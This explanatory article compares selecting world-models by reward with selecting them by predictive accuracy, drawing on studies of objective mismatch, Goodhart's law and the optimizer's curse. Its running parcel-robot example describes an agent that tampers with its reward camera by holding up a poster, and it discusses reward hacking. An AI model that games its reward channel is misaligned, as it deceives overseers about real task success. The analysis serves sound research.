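# Choosing World-Models by Reward, and How to Keep Them Accurate

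## What does it mean to choose a world-model by reward?

A world-model predicts what an agent will observe next, given what has happened so far and the action the agent takes. Robots and game-playing programs use world-models to predict the results of actions before taking them. Often there are several candidate models, which can be judged by how well they predict or by how much reward the agent earns when it acts on them. These two tests usually agree, since accurate predictions tend to help an agent choose good actions, but an agent that keeps whichever model earned the most reward can end up with an inaccurate one.

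*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world-model to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. The team complains that AI researchers now use the term for very different systems and do not agree on what such a model should predict. The predictive sense given above is narrower than some of those uses, but it lets us grade the predictions.

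### The parts of the agent

A robot might put parcels in a bin while a camera above the bin reports how many are in it. The robot's world-model gives a probability for each count the camera might report next, depending on the robot's action, such as closing its gripper or swinging its arm. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a model as a conditional probability, $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $a_t$ is the current action, and $h_t$ is the history of every observation and action up to now.

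A world-model only makes predictions, so an agent also needs a policy, a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. A planner is the procedure that turns a world-model and a goal into a policy. One common planner, model predictive control, uses the model to predict the outcomes of many candidate action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again from the new observation. We write $\pi_M$ for the policy that the planner produces from model $M$. The selector is the person or process that decides which world-model to keep, such as an engineer comparing benchmark results or a routine inside the agent.

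"Reward" can mean two things. The intended reward is what the designers want the reward to measure, which for this robot is parcels in the bin. The observed reward is the number the robot receives, here the camera's count. Many authors call these the "true" reward and the "proxy". The sensors, code and people that produce the observed reward make up the reward channel. Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that some sensor or circuit has to compute the reward, although reinforcement learning theory usually treats it as simply coming from the environment. They note that an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with that sensor or circuit, and they describe an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and might simply close its eyes.

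### Two rules for keeping a model

| | Selection by reward | Selection by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model $M$ with the highest | $R_{\text{obs}}(\pi_M)$, the observed return of $\pi_M$ in the real environment | $\sum_t \ln M(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the total log score of $M$'s predictions |
| What the selector needs | A run of each $\pi_M$ | A record of histories, actions and what followed |
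| Errors that count | Only those that change what the agent earns | Any error about something in the record |

The return is the total reward from a run. Because luck makes returns vary between runs, a careful selector averages over several. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A model that gave probability 0.9 to an event that then occurred scores −0.105, and a model that gave it 0.1 scores −2.303, so scores closer to zero are better. Maximising the sum of these scores is called maximum likelihood, which Zhu describes as a standard objective for training world-models. Some other formulas for grading forecasts don't give the true probabilities the best average score.

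The reward in the first rule is the reward received when $\pi_M$ acts in the real environment, not the reward $M$ predicts. If models were chosen by predicted reward, a model that predicted a thousand parcels in the bin after every action would beat all its rivals, however wrong it was. Ordinary models cause a milder form of this problem. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* that a planner choosing the best-looking of many nearly equal plans tends to pick the one whose reward the model overestimates most. If the errors behave like independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log L}$ with the number $L$ of near-tied plans.

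*MA-WAM* (2026), which studies several agents planning jointly with a learned model, separates predicted reward from received reward. The experimenters restore the simulator to the same state before each candidate plan, run the plan, and add up the rewards to get its realised return. They define selection regret as the best realised return minus the realised return of the plan the model ranked first. Selection by reward also uses only realised returns, but it compares whole models rather than plans under one model.

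*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that comes close to the first rule in practice. It puts different image- and video-generating world-models into the same planning loop and measures how often the agent succeeds with each. A proposal policy suggests several plans, the world-model generates what the agent would see under each, a scoring step picks a plan, and the agent carries it out in a simulated building. In one task, the agent has to identify an object that may be partly hidden. A vision-language model planning without a world-model succeeded in 50.27% of episodes. Adding a world-model raised this to between 55.35% and 64.79%, depending on the model, and the models with the best-looking output were not reliably the most useful.

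The results also show that return depends on the planner as well as the world-model. A version of Stable Video Diffusion with extra training on actions and their outcomes reached 20.83% success at navigating to a target when a simple heuristic proposed the plans, and 43.05% when a vision-language model proposed them. A selector who changes the model and the planner at once therefore learns little about the effect of either.

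*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) treats the real-world performance of an agent trained inside a world model as the "gold standard metric" for that model, but acknowledges that this result gives little insight into particular failures.

The two rules can disagree even when the reward is sound. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train a model to predict the next step and hope that good control will follow, but in their experiments the likelihood of the predictions did not always correlate with performance on the task. In a recent study by Lu and colleagues, further training cut prediction error by 23% in two set-ups. The planner's choices improved in a block-pushing task, closing half the gap to the choices it would have made had it known the true outcomes,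 but did not improve in a task with a cube. This is because a planner only compares plans. If an error raises every plan's predicted score by the same amount, removing it makes the model more accurate without changing what the robot does.

### The parcel robot

Now give the parcel robot three candidate world-models and one planner, which aims at parcels in the bin. The bin holds ten.

The first model is true. With it, the robot bins 8 parcels in the time allowed and the camera reports 8. The second model is wrong only about the colour of the corridor lights. Nothing the robot does depends on those lights, so it again bins 8 parcels and the camera reports 8. The third model wrongly represents a poster of a full bin, held in front of the camera, as a full bin. The planner searches for the quickest way to fill the bin and finds the poster. The robot holds it up, and the camera reports 10 while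 the bin stays empty.

| World-model | Its error | What the robot does | Observed reward (camera's count) | Intended reward (parcels in the bin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | Bins parcels | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong lights | Colour of the corridor lights | Bins parcels | 8 | 8 |
| Deluded | Equates a poster of a full bin with a full bin | Holds up the poster | 10 | 0 |

Selection by reward keeps the third model. The true model lost because its planner was after parcels and so left the poster alone.

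Which model selection by accuracy favors depends on the record. If the record includes the corridor lights and the result of somebody looking into the bin, the true model beats both others. If it contains only camera counts, the deluded model may look accurate, because it predicted a count of 10 and the camera reported 10. The model is wrong about the bin, which is out of the camera's view while the poster is up.

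### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, including the regressional and the extremal. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the correlation held. The poster is an example of the extremal kind, because the count follows the parcels during ordinary work, which doesn't include holding up a poster.

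Selection by reward uses the observed reward as its measure. The observed reward may be a proxy for the intended reward or for the model's accuracy, and it helps to keep these two separate.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The parcel robot's count and its intended reward, the number of parcels binned, meet this definition. Switching from binning parcels to holding up the poster raises the count from 8 to 10 but lowers the number of parcels binned from 8 to 0. Rewards can be hackable without anyone fooling a sensor. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot should clean three rooms of equal worth but earns reward only for the attic. The observed reward then ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would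 prefer the reverse.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a guide. The theorem establishes that some pair of policies exists that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, but a selector with three models compares only three policies, which may not include such a pair. They also show that for any finite set of policies, there are non-trivial reward pairs that cannot be hacked. The camera's count would have been a good guide to parcels if the selector had compared only the first two models, but adding the third made it a bad one.

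A planner with an accurate world-model can still fail if its reward model is faulty. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained reward models on judgements of which of two clips showed the better behaviour, then had a planner search for plans that scored well. In their main experiments the planner used the simulator's true dynamics, so errors in a world-model could not explain any failure. When the task was to open a drawer and the reward model was trained on 300 judgements by one of the authors, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at the harder settings it stayed shut in all 20. Across their tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward models still agreed with 75% to 97% of the judgements held back from training.

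Goodhart's law does not always hold, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and study how the expected goal changes as the required value of the measure rises. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, it rises by about 0.8 units for each extra unit of the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which very large discrepancies are fairly common and tend to occur with small values of the goal, and there the expected goal falls to zero. For the parcel robot, the discrepancy is the count minus the number of parcels binned, which is 0, 0 and 10 for the three models. Three models are too few to form a distribution, but they clearly resemble the second case, because a robot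 holding a poster is not binning parcels.

Observed reward may also be used as a proxy for accuracy, and a better reward channel only partly helps with this. If the designers install a camera that no poster can fool, the deluded model gets a reward of 0 and drops out, and observed reward ranks all three models by number of parcels, as intended. But the true model and the one with the wrong lights still tie at 8, so selecting by reward gives no reason to prefer the true one.

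## When can a false model earn more than the true one?

The deluded model earned more than the true one because the planner optimized for parcels while the selector scored models by the camera's count. If the planner also optimized for the count, and always found the best policy under whatever model it had, no false model could have a higher expected return than the true one.

### The no-advantage result

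Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected observed return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, $V_M(\pi)$ for the return that model $M$ predicts for it, and $T$ for the true model. The proof takes two lines:

1. Since $T$ is true, $V_T(\pi) = V(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, so $\pi_T$, which maximises $V_T$, also maximises $V$.
2. Hence $V(\pi_T) \ge V(\pi_M)$ for every model $M$.

Hutter gives the same inequality in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* for environments where the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. In that setting, reward is part of the observation, so a model that predicts observations correctly also predicts observed reward correctly. The result does not guarantee anything about the intended reward.

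A false model can still tie with the true one, as the model with the wrong corridor lights did at 8. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues point out in *Mismatched No More* (2021) that a model with large errors may lead to a high return if the errors are in situations the policy never reaches.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, work out which errors are harmless. A model yields an optimal policy if, in every situation, the action that looks best under the model really is best. One way to meet this condition is to misjudge the future by the same amount whatever the agent does. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from situation $s$, and $s'$ the situation that follows action $a$. It is enough that

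$$\mathbb{E}_T[V^*(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}_M[V^*(s') \mid s,a] = \Delta,$$

with the same constant $\Delta$ for every $s$ and $a$.

Their battery example shows a harmful error. At each step the operator can buy or sell energy, up to a quarter of the battery's capacity, and buying costs twice what selling brings in. Local use and generation shift the charge at random by up to 5% of capacity. A model that leaves out these random shifts is right on average, but the policy it produces is much worse than the best one, because good trading takes the battery down to empty, where overshooting brings a heavy penalty. The same omission would do no harm if the dynamics were linear and the cost quadratic.

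The no-advantage result can fail in four ways.

### The planner aims at something else

The parcel robot is an example of this. The true model predicts that holding up the poster will bring a count of 10 and leave the bin empty. If the robot keeps the true model but its planner aims for a high count, it will hold up the poster even though the model predicts an empty bin.

| World-model | Planner's aim | What the robot does | Camera's count | Parcels in the bin | Model's prediction about the bin |
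|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Parcels | Bins parcels | 8 | 8 | Right |
| Deluded | Parcels | Holds up the poster | 10 | 0 | Wrong: full |
| True | Camera's count | Holds up the poster | 10 | 0 | Right: empty |

In the last two cases the robot is tampering, which means changing what the sensor picks up instead of the thing it is there to measure. Only one of the two robots has an inaccurate model. The other is an accurate exploiter, which exploits the reward channel with a correct picture of the bin. Exploiting the channel and being inaccurate are therefore separate failures, and we can't tell them apart from the observed reward, because both robots earn 10.

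They also need different repairs. If engineers correct the deluded model's mistake about posters, its planner goes back to putting parcels in the bin. The same correction wouldn't change what the accurate exploiter does, because its model already predicts an empty bin. That robot needs a planner with a different goal, or a camera that posters can't fool.

A false model can be favoured even without tampering if the planner and the selector use different measures of success. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three versions of a world-model in a simulation where a dot must reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. The model turns each image into a list of 192 numbers, called an encoding, and predicts the next encoding. The planner looks for actions that bring the predicted encoding close to the encoding of the goal image, but the reported result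 is the share of goals reached.

| Prediction error (1 = as bad as assuming nothing moves) | Goals reached, 25 steps away | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

More accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate model did best on distant goals by a wide margin. A selector that scored models on distant goals would have kept that model.

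Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traces this to the planner's aim. In the most accurate model, the distance between encodings grows with real distance, levels off at about 80 units, and shrinks beyond about 120, so moving away from a far-off goal can look like progress. Singh then changed the planner's aim to an estimate of the steps remaining to the goal, without changing the model. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%.

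That before-and-after comparison is the strongest evidence, since only the aim changed. The comparison between models is weaker because each came from a single training run, and the least accurate one also differed in other ways, such as seeing one past frame instead of three. In addition, its 80% came under the old aim, so it isn't directly comparable with the 98%.

### The true model is not among the candidates

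The no-advantage result is that no model earns more than the true one. It doesn't establish which model will earn the most when the true one isn't available, and the model that does may well be the worst predictor of those remaining.

Suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet in each round. Accepting gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.10 per round. Declining gives 0. The selector has two models, which assign winning probabilities of 0.49 and 0.95. If a model assigns probability $p$, its predicted return for accepting is $2p - 1$. Its expected log score is $0.55 \ln p + 0.45 \ln(1-p)$, provided somebody records the outcome even when the agent declines.

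| Model's chance of winning | Predicted return from accepting | Agent's choice | Real expected return per round | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.02 | Declines | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Accepts | 0.10 | −1.376 |
| 0.55 (true, not on offer) | 0.10 | Accepts | 0.10 | −0.688 |

Selection by reward keeps the 0.95 model, while selection by accuracy keeps the 0.49 model, which is nearly as accurate as the true model. The agent's choice depends only on whether the model's probability is above or below one half. The 0.95 model is off by 0.40 but is above one half, as the true probability is, so the agent still chooses correctly. The 0.49 model is off by only 0.06, but this puts it below one half and leads the agent to the wrong choice.

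Selecting a model by reward is fine if the only goal is to make money from this bet. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the winning model for something else. For example, if a loss cost 2 instead of 1, accepting would lose an average of 0.35 a round, but the agent with the 0.95 model would still accept.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that looks accurate can lead to the wrong choice. The AI agents in the paper have to choose which of several computer programs to keep. In a simplified case, running a program produces a log of eleven entries, each 0 or 1. One entry records whether the program succeeded, and the other ten have no bearing on success. Program A succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its other entries is 1 with probability 0.1. Program B succeeds with probability 0.3, and each of its other entries is 1 with probability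 0.9. Every available model has to use a single probability for all eleven entries of a program's log.

The best fit to the whole log gives about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B. An agent with this model picks B every time and loses 0.5 in expected reward. If the engineers fit the same kind of model to the success entry alone, it gives 0.8 and 0.3, and the agent picks A. This second model predicts everything else terribly. Its expected log score on A's whole log is about −15.2, against −4.9 for the first model. Selection by reward would still keep it. With these probabilities, one irrelevant entry would have been enough to mislead the first model.

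A longer record doesn't help, because the whole-log fit settles on the same wrong probabilities. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues make the general point in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* that when no candidate can represent the real dynamics, even unlimited data and computation do not guarantee that the best predictor leads to the best policy. Much of the reassuring theory excludes this case. Hutter proves that an agent averaging over many candidate environments can approach the best possible average reward if any policy can, but the proof requires the true environment to be one of the candidates. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), about an idealised agent of this kind, acknowledges that such agents typically work well only under that assumption.

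However, a learner can sometimes find an optimal policy without having the true model available. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) identifies conditions under which simple learning algorithms do this even though every model available to them gets the values of actions badly wrong.

### A model error cancels a planner error

Suppose a bug in the parcel robot's planner adds 10 cm to every reach, and the bin is 60 cm away. With the true model, the arm reaches 70 cm and the parcels land behind the bin. A false model that puts the bin at 50 cm makes the arm reach 60 cm, so the parcels drop in. Selection by reward therefore keeps the false model, but once somebody fixes the bug, the arm stops 10 cm short of the bin.

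In practice, the planner more often fails because it can examine only a limited number of plans. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced a learned model with the simulator's real dynamics without increasing the planner's search. In the two-room task, success went from 87.7% to 85.5%, a drop small enough to be chance, and in nearly all the failures the planner hadn't found any plan that reached the goal. On a task with a cube, the real dynamics raised success from 66.2% to 76.8%. So a perfect model can bring no improvement when the planner searches too little, but these results don't show that the learned model's errors helped.

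A planner's limitation can also make up for a faulty model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes planners designed to give less weight to distant rewards than the task does. This reduces the harm from a model learned from little data, and the best planning horizon gets longer as the model improves. Testing the same models with a shorter or longer horizon may therefore change which one earns the most reward.

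### Luck

The no-advantage result compares expected returns, but selection relies on the returns from actual trials. For example, a true model might have an expected return of 1 and each of 100 false models an expected return of 0, with every trial adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. If each model gets one trial, the true model's return is 1 on average, while the highest return among the false models is about 2.5 on average. The true model has the highest return only about 8% of the time.

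The 2.5 is the expected value of the largest of $n = 100$ draws from a standard normal distribution,

$$n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the distribution and $\Phi$ the probability of a draw below $x$. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this formula and a way to evaluate it numerically.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the general effect. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. With three options whose true value is 0, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. With thirty, it is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. So the more models a selector tries, the more the winner's result will overstate its true value. In simulations from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their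 paper, the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

Averaging over $k$ trials divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so the best false model's average falls to about $2.5/\sqrt{k}$. With seven trials per model, that average is 0.95, just below the true model's 1. With 100 trials, it is 0.25, and the true model almost always wins. Rerunning only the winner is a check that takes fewer trials, since a model that won by luck goes back to averaging 0.

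More data fixes only the failures caused by luck. In the other cases, a thousand extra runs would strengthen the evidence that the deluded model brings a count of 10, that the 0.95 model makes money, and that the arm hits the bin when the model puts the bin in the wrong place, because all three are true. To get rid of the false models, engineers have to change the planner's objective, add a better candidate model or fix the planner. New observations can help them build that candidate, unless the robot collected those observations while holding a poster in front of its camera.

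## Why do engineers choose models by reward?

An engineer who wants a drone to hover in one spot can test a model most directly by flying the drone with it and measuring how well the drone hovers. The model doesn't need to predict everything about the surrounding air. The case for this test is stronger when none of the candidate models is true, as is usual with real machines. The engineer then has to choose which errors to accept, and a real flight lowers a model's score only for errors that make the drone fly worse. The flight also includes effects the engineer left out of the model, such as drag or a sluggish motor.

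Return also lets engineers compare models whose prediction errors aren't comparable. Many recent world-models, like Singh's, predict encodings of images, and each model has its own encoding. A bad encoding can make prediction trivially easy. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the part of one model's training that keeps encodings spread out. The encodings collapsed towards each other and prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude. An engineer choosing by accuracy would have kept the collapsed model, even though the planner's success fell on every task.

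### Objective mismatch

Control engineers traditionally collected data from the whole range of situations a machine could be in, fitted one accurate model, and used it for any task. Lambert and colleagues point out that this approach, called system identification, assumes practically unlimited data. A learning robot has much less, and most of it comes from attempts at a single task. Its model will be more accurate in some situations than in others, so the model's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how well the robot will perform.

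To test this, they collected 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. They measured the average reward a planner earned with each model over ten trials and compared it with the likelihood the model gave to three kinds of data. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more, but with a lot of scatter. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible situations, and neither machine showed a clear trend on data from the full range. This makes sense, because expert runs contain mostly situations that a good controller will meet. The team reports on the paper's project page, *mbrl mismatch*, that calculating likelihood on continuous stretches of a run, instead of random samples, slightly raised the correlation for the cart.

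They also sabotaged a cart model that earned a reward of 176, where an expert run earns about 180. They searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood, and altered only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward dropped to 98, while the likelihood on the model's own training data slightly improved. Ordinary training doesn't search for such changes, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they arise, but it shows that a model with a good likelihood can still produce very bad control.

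Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data close to the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but they had to know the best path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers later attempts to fix the problem. An older approach, which predates the term "objective mismatch", is to choose models by how well the real machine performs with them.

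### Tuning a model on the real machine

Bansal, Calandra and colleagues (2017), in *Goal-Driven Dynamics Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, describe what is probably the purest example of selection by reward. Their method, aDOBO, uses a linear world-model,

$$z_{k+1} = A z_k + B u_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the state of the machine at step $k$, such as its position and heading, and $u_k$ is the control input. The entries of the matrices $A$ and $B$ are the model's parameters, $\theta$. The method looks for the parameters with the lowest cost $J(\theta)$ on the real machine, which is the same as looking for the highest reward:

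1. Choose values for $\theta$.
2. Compute the control inputs that would minimise the cost if this model were true.
3. Apply the first input to the real machine, measure the new state, and plan again from there until the run ends.
4. Calculate the cost of the run from the measured states and inputs.
5. Use all the costs so far to estimate how cost depends on $\theta$, and how uncertain that estimate is. Try next the $\theta$ with the largest expected improvement on the best run, and return to step 2.

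The last step is Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for a minimum when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. The method never compares a predicted state with a measured one.

In one simulation, a car had to drive to a target position and heading. A linear model of the car, with three state variables and two control inputs, has 15 parameters. Starting from a random model, aDOBO, which selects models by reward, came within 10% of the lowest possible cost in 100 trials. For comparison, Bansal and colleagues refitted a linear model after every run to minimise its prediction error. After 600 runs, the cost with that model was still 71% above the optimum on average, against 1.8% for aDOBO. The car's motion isn't linear, and the accuracy-based fit minimised error over every state the car had visited, including those far from the target. On a system that was linear, the same fit found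 the true dynamics within five runs, so the advantage of selecting by reward here depended on no linear model being able to match the car's true dynamics.

Bansal and colleagues note that the winning model "may not correspond to an actual linearization of the system", meaning that it need not be a straight-line approximation to the real dynamics at any point. In their simplest example, the real system is $z_{k+1} = z_k + u_k$, so both true parameters are 1, and the cost is the sum of the squared states and inputs. aDOBO found parameters of 1.69 and 2.45 and still reached the lowest possible cost of 1.61.

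This happens because, over a long run, the best plan under any such model is to set $u = -Kz$ for some number $K$, so the model affects the machine only through $K$. The true parameters and the learned ones give the same $K$, and many other wrong pairs would too, since there are two parameters and only one $K$.

| | True model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 and 1 | 1.69 and 2.45 |
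| $K$ | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Predicted next state, starting from 1 | 0.38 (correct) | 0.18 |
| $K$ if squared inputs count ten times as much | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Real cost in that case | 3.70 | 4.68 |

In the last two rows, the task penalizes control effort more heavily. The learned model's total penalty is now 27% higher than the true model's, although the machine has not changed. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned for one task may do badly on a similar one.

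They also tried the method on a real four-rotor drone, the tiny Crazyflie 2.0, which had to fly to a target position. The standard controller used a full physics model of the drone, while aDOBO learned only the part that governs horizontal velocity. aDOBO did worse at first, overtook the standard controller within a few runs, and was 12% better after 45 runs. Every test flight includes some real effects that the physics model leaves out. The gain is modest and comes from a single task, but the standard controller was a strong baseline.

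Tuning the controller directly, without a model, was faster on simple tasks. But when Bansal and colleagues added limits on a system's position and speed, tuning a linear controller left the control cost as much as 80% above the optimum, because the best controller was no longer linear. Tuning every control input separately left it 263% above the optimum after 600 runs, compared with 17% for aDOBO. A few model parameters, combined with a planner, can produce behaviour that would take many more numbers to specify directly. However, Bayesian optimisation can handle only about 30 to 40 parameters, and the search may try a model that makes the machine unstable.

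Beckers, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-loop Model Selection for Kernel-based Models using Bayesian Optimization*, extended the idea to models that can represent curves. In a simulation with 11 data points, the model with the lowest estimated prediction error was a straight line, with an error of 0.913 and a control cost of 204.5. Selecting by control cost produced a curved model with an estimated error of 2.491 and a control cost of 16.4. The curved model also followed the real system more closely, so the error estimates from so few points were misleading. In this case, selecting by reward improved accuracy as well as control. On a real robot arm stirring a fluid, 100 trials of the method cut the tracking error by 30%.

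### Which errors reach the decision

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tried to identify which prediction errors hurt a planner. They built a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six don't, such as the position of a wandering object. The researchers then added noise to a perfect model, choosing which numbers to disturb.

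Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had errors only in the irrelevant numbers, and its agent reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. The second had most of its error in the relevant numbers, and its agent reached the goal 37% of the time. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. The correlation between success and error in the relevant numbers alone was −0.84.

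These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others could not have affected it, and 48 of the 55 models were the perfect model plus noise. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that learned from data, and the one with the smallest relevant error reached the goal only 4% of the time. In another case, a model was trained on random moves, which rarely included picking up a key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that the agent carries the key after picking it up. The agent never reached the goal, so a trial run exposes this kind of mistake immediately.

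Which errors matter also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added a version in which a colour signals which of two goals is safe. A model with noise in the colour succeeded 97% of the time when colour was irrelevant, but only 82% of the time in this version. Their measure requires someone to specify what is relevant, and their attempt to estimate this from data failed. An engineer who can't specify what is relevant has good reason to test the model with real runs instead, although a run on the first task would not have revealed the problem with the second.

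Min and colleagues studied models that had learned from data, on four simulated tasks. They restored the simulator to the same state again and again and tried 300 plans from each of 256 starting states per task. This let them split a model's error into a part common to all the plans and a part that differs between plans. If $p_j$ is the predicted outcome of plan $j$, $z_j$ is the real one, and bars denote averages over the $K$ plans, then

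$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z)\rVert^2.$$

The common part of the error was clearly larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Min and colleagues then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time. In 6 of the 16, correcting the part that differs between plans led to better choices than correcting the common part, even though it left more total error. The planner ranked the plans more accurately, and its top 30 were better on average. Correcting the common part did not clearly lead to better choices in any combination, but the other ten results were inconclusive on at least one measure.

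Errors common to every plan can still matter. An error that adds the same amount to every plan's *score* cancels out, but an error $e$ that shifts every predicted *outcome* may not. If the planner scores plans by squared distance to the goal, the shift changes the gap between plans $i$ and $j$ by $2e \cdot (p_i - p_j)$, which can reverse their order. In a separate experiment with a fifth model, correcting the common part of the error worked better on two tasks. All these corrections used knowledge of the future that no robot has. In 72 training runs aimed at similar improvements, some of the errors shrank, but the team could not confirm that the planner succeeded more often.

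*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), argues that many researchers have forgotten the lesson of objective mismatch. It ranks evidence on eight levels, from whether a generated video looks realistic to whether using the model leads to better decisions. The survey accepts realism as the right test for a video generator, but not for a model meant to guide a robot.

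The survey also warns against relying on success alone, since it doesn't isolate the world-model's contribution. Many of the roughly 40 most relevant works reported only image quality and final success. About a dozen checked whether the world-model ranked policies in the same order as reality. Essentially none reported what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap. With $\hat\pi$ for the policy that comes out of optimising against model $M$, the gap is

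$$V_M(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi),$$

the return the model predicts for that policy minus the return it really gets. A large gap means that the optimiser has found behaviour that looks good only in the model.

### Predicting the reward without the world

If only the reward matters, engineers might not need to predict anything else. Lee and colleagues propose replacing the world-model with a "World Reward Model". For AI agents that write machine-learning programs, this model takes two programs and gives the probability that each would score higher than the other, without predicting what would happen when they run.

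First predicting a program's run provably can't beat the best possible direct choice from the same information. The prediction comes entirely from the task description and the code, which the direct chooser also has, so it adds no evidence, whereas actually running the program does. The theorem compares ideal choosers, however, and a real system might still do better by reasoning through the run first.

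Their model, ForeCritic, learned from 5,000 pairs of programs whose real test scores were known. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time. This fell to 71.5% when neither program had appeared in its training data. General-purpose language models were right 53% to 62% of the time, though some of them, such as GPT-5.1, are now well behind the best models. In a small test on new programs, ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 63.7%, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

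Three programming agents finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster with ForeCritic, since they no longer had to run every candidate or wait for a language model to judge it. Two kept almost the same average score and the third improved from 0.527 to 0.607, though with only one run per task. All three scored worse with another fast chooser that was right 56% of the time, so speed alone wasn't enough. Engineers lose a lot of information in exchange for ForeCritic's speed, since it gives them a probability of winning but not why a program would fail or how much memory it would use.

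### Who measured the reward

The policies in these experiments could not alter the equipment that measured their reward. A motion-capture system in the room and the drone's own sensors tracked its flight, and its controller could change only its thrust and tilt. In the grid world, the simulator determined whether the agent had reached the goal. ForeCritic learned from test scores that somebody else had already recorded. Good results under these conditions are strong evidence that selection by reward finds useful models when the measurement is secure.

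The parcel robot's camera isn't secure, and the exploitability gap wouldn't reveal the problem. The deluded model predicts the camera's count correctly, so the gap is zero. If somebody counts the parcels in the bin instead, the gap is 10.

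## How inaccurate are models shaped by reward?

A model that engineers keep because of its reward can still be badly wrong, even if nobody can fool the camera above the parcel bin and the robot's planner aims at exactly what the camera counts. This is because the reward depends on the model only through what the robot does with it.

In this example, the robot is at a junction and can take the left or right corridor. Either corridor can lead to an open bay, where the robot unloads 10 parcels, or a blocked bay, where it unloads none, and chance partly decides which. The junction and the two bays are the only states, and the false model is wrong only about the right corridor.

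| | Chance of reaching the open bay from the left corridor | Chance of reaching it from the right corridor | Expected parcels, always turning left | Expected parcels, always turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8 | 9 |
| False model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8 | 3 |

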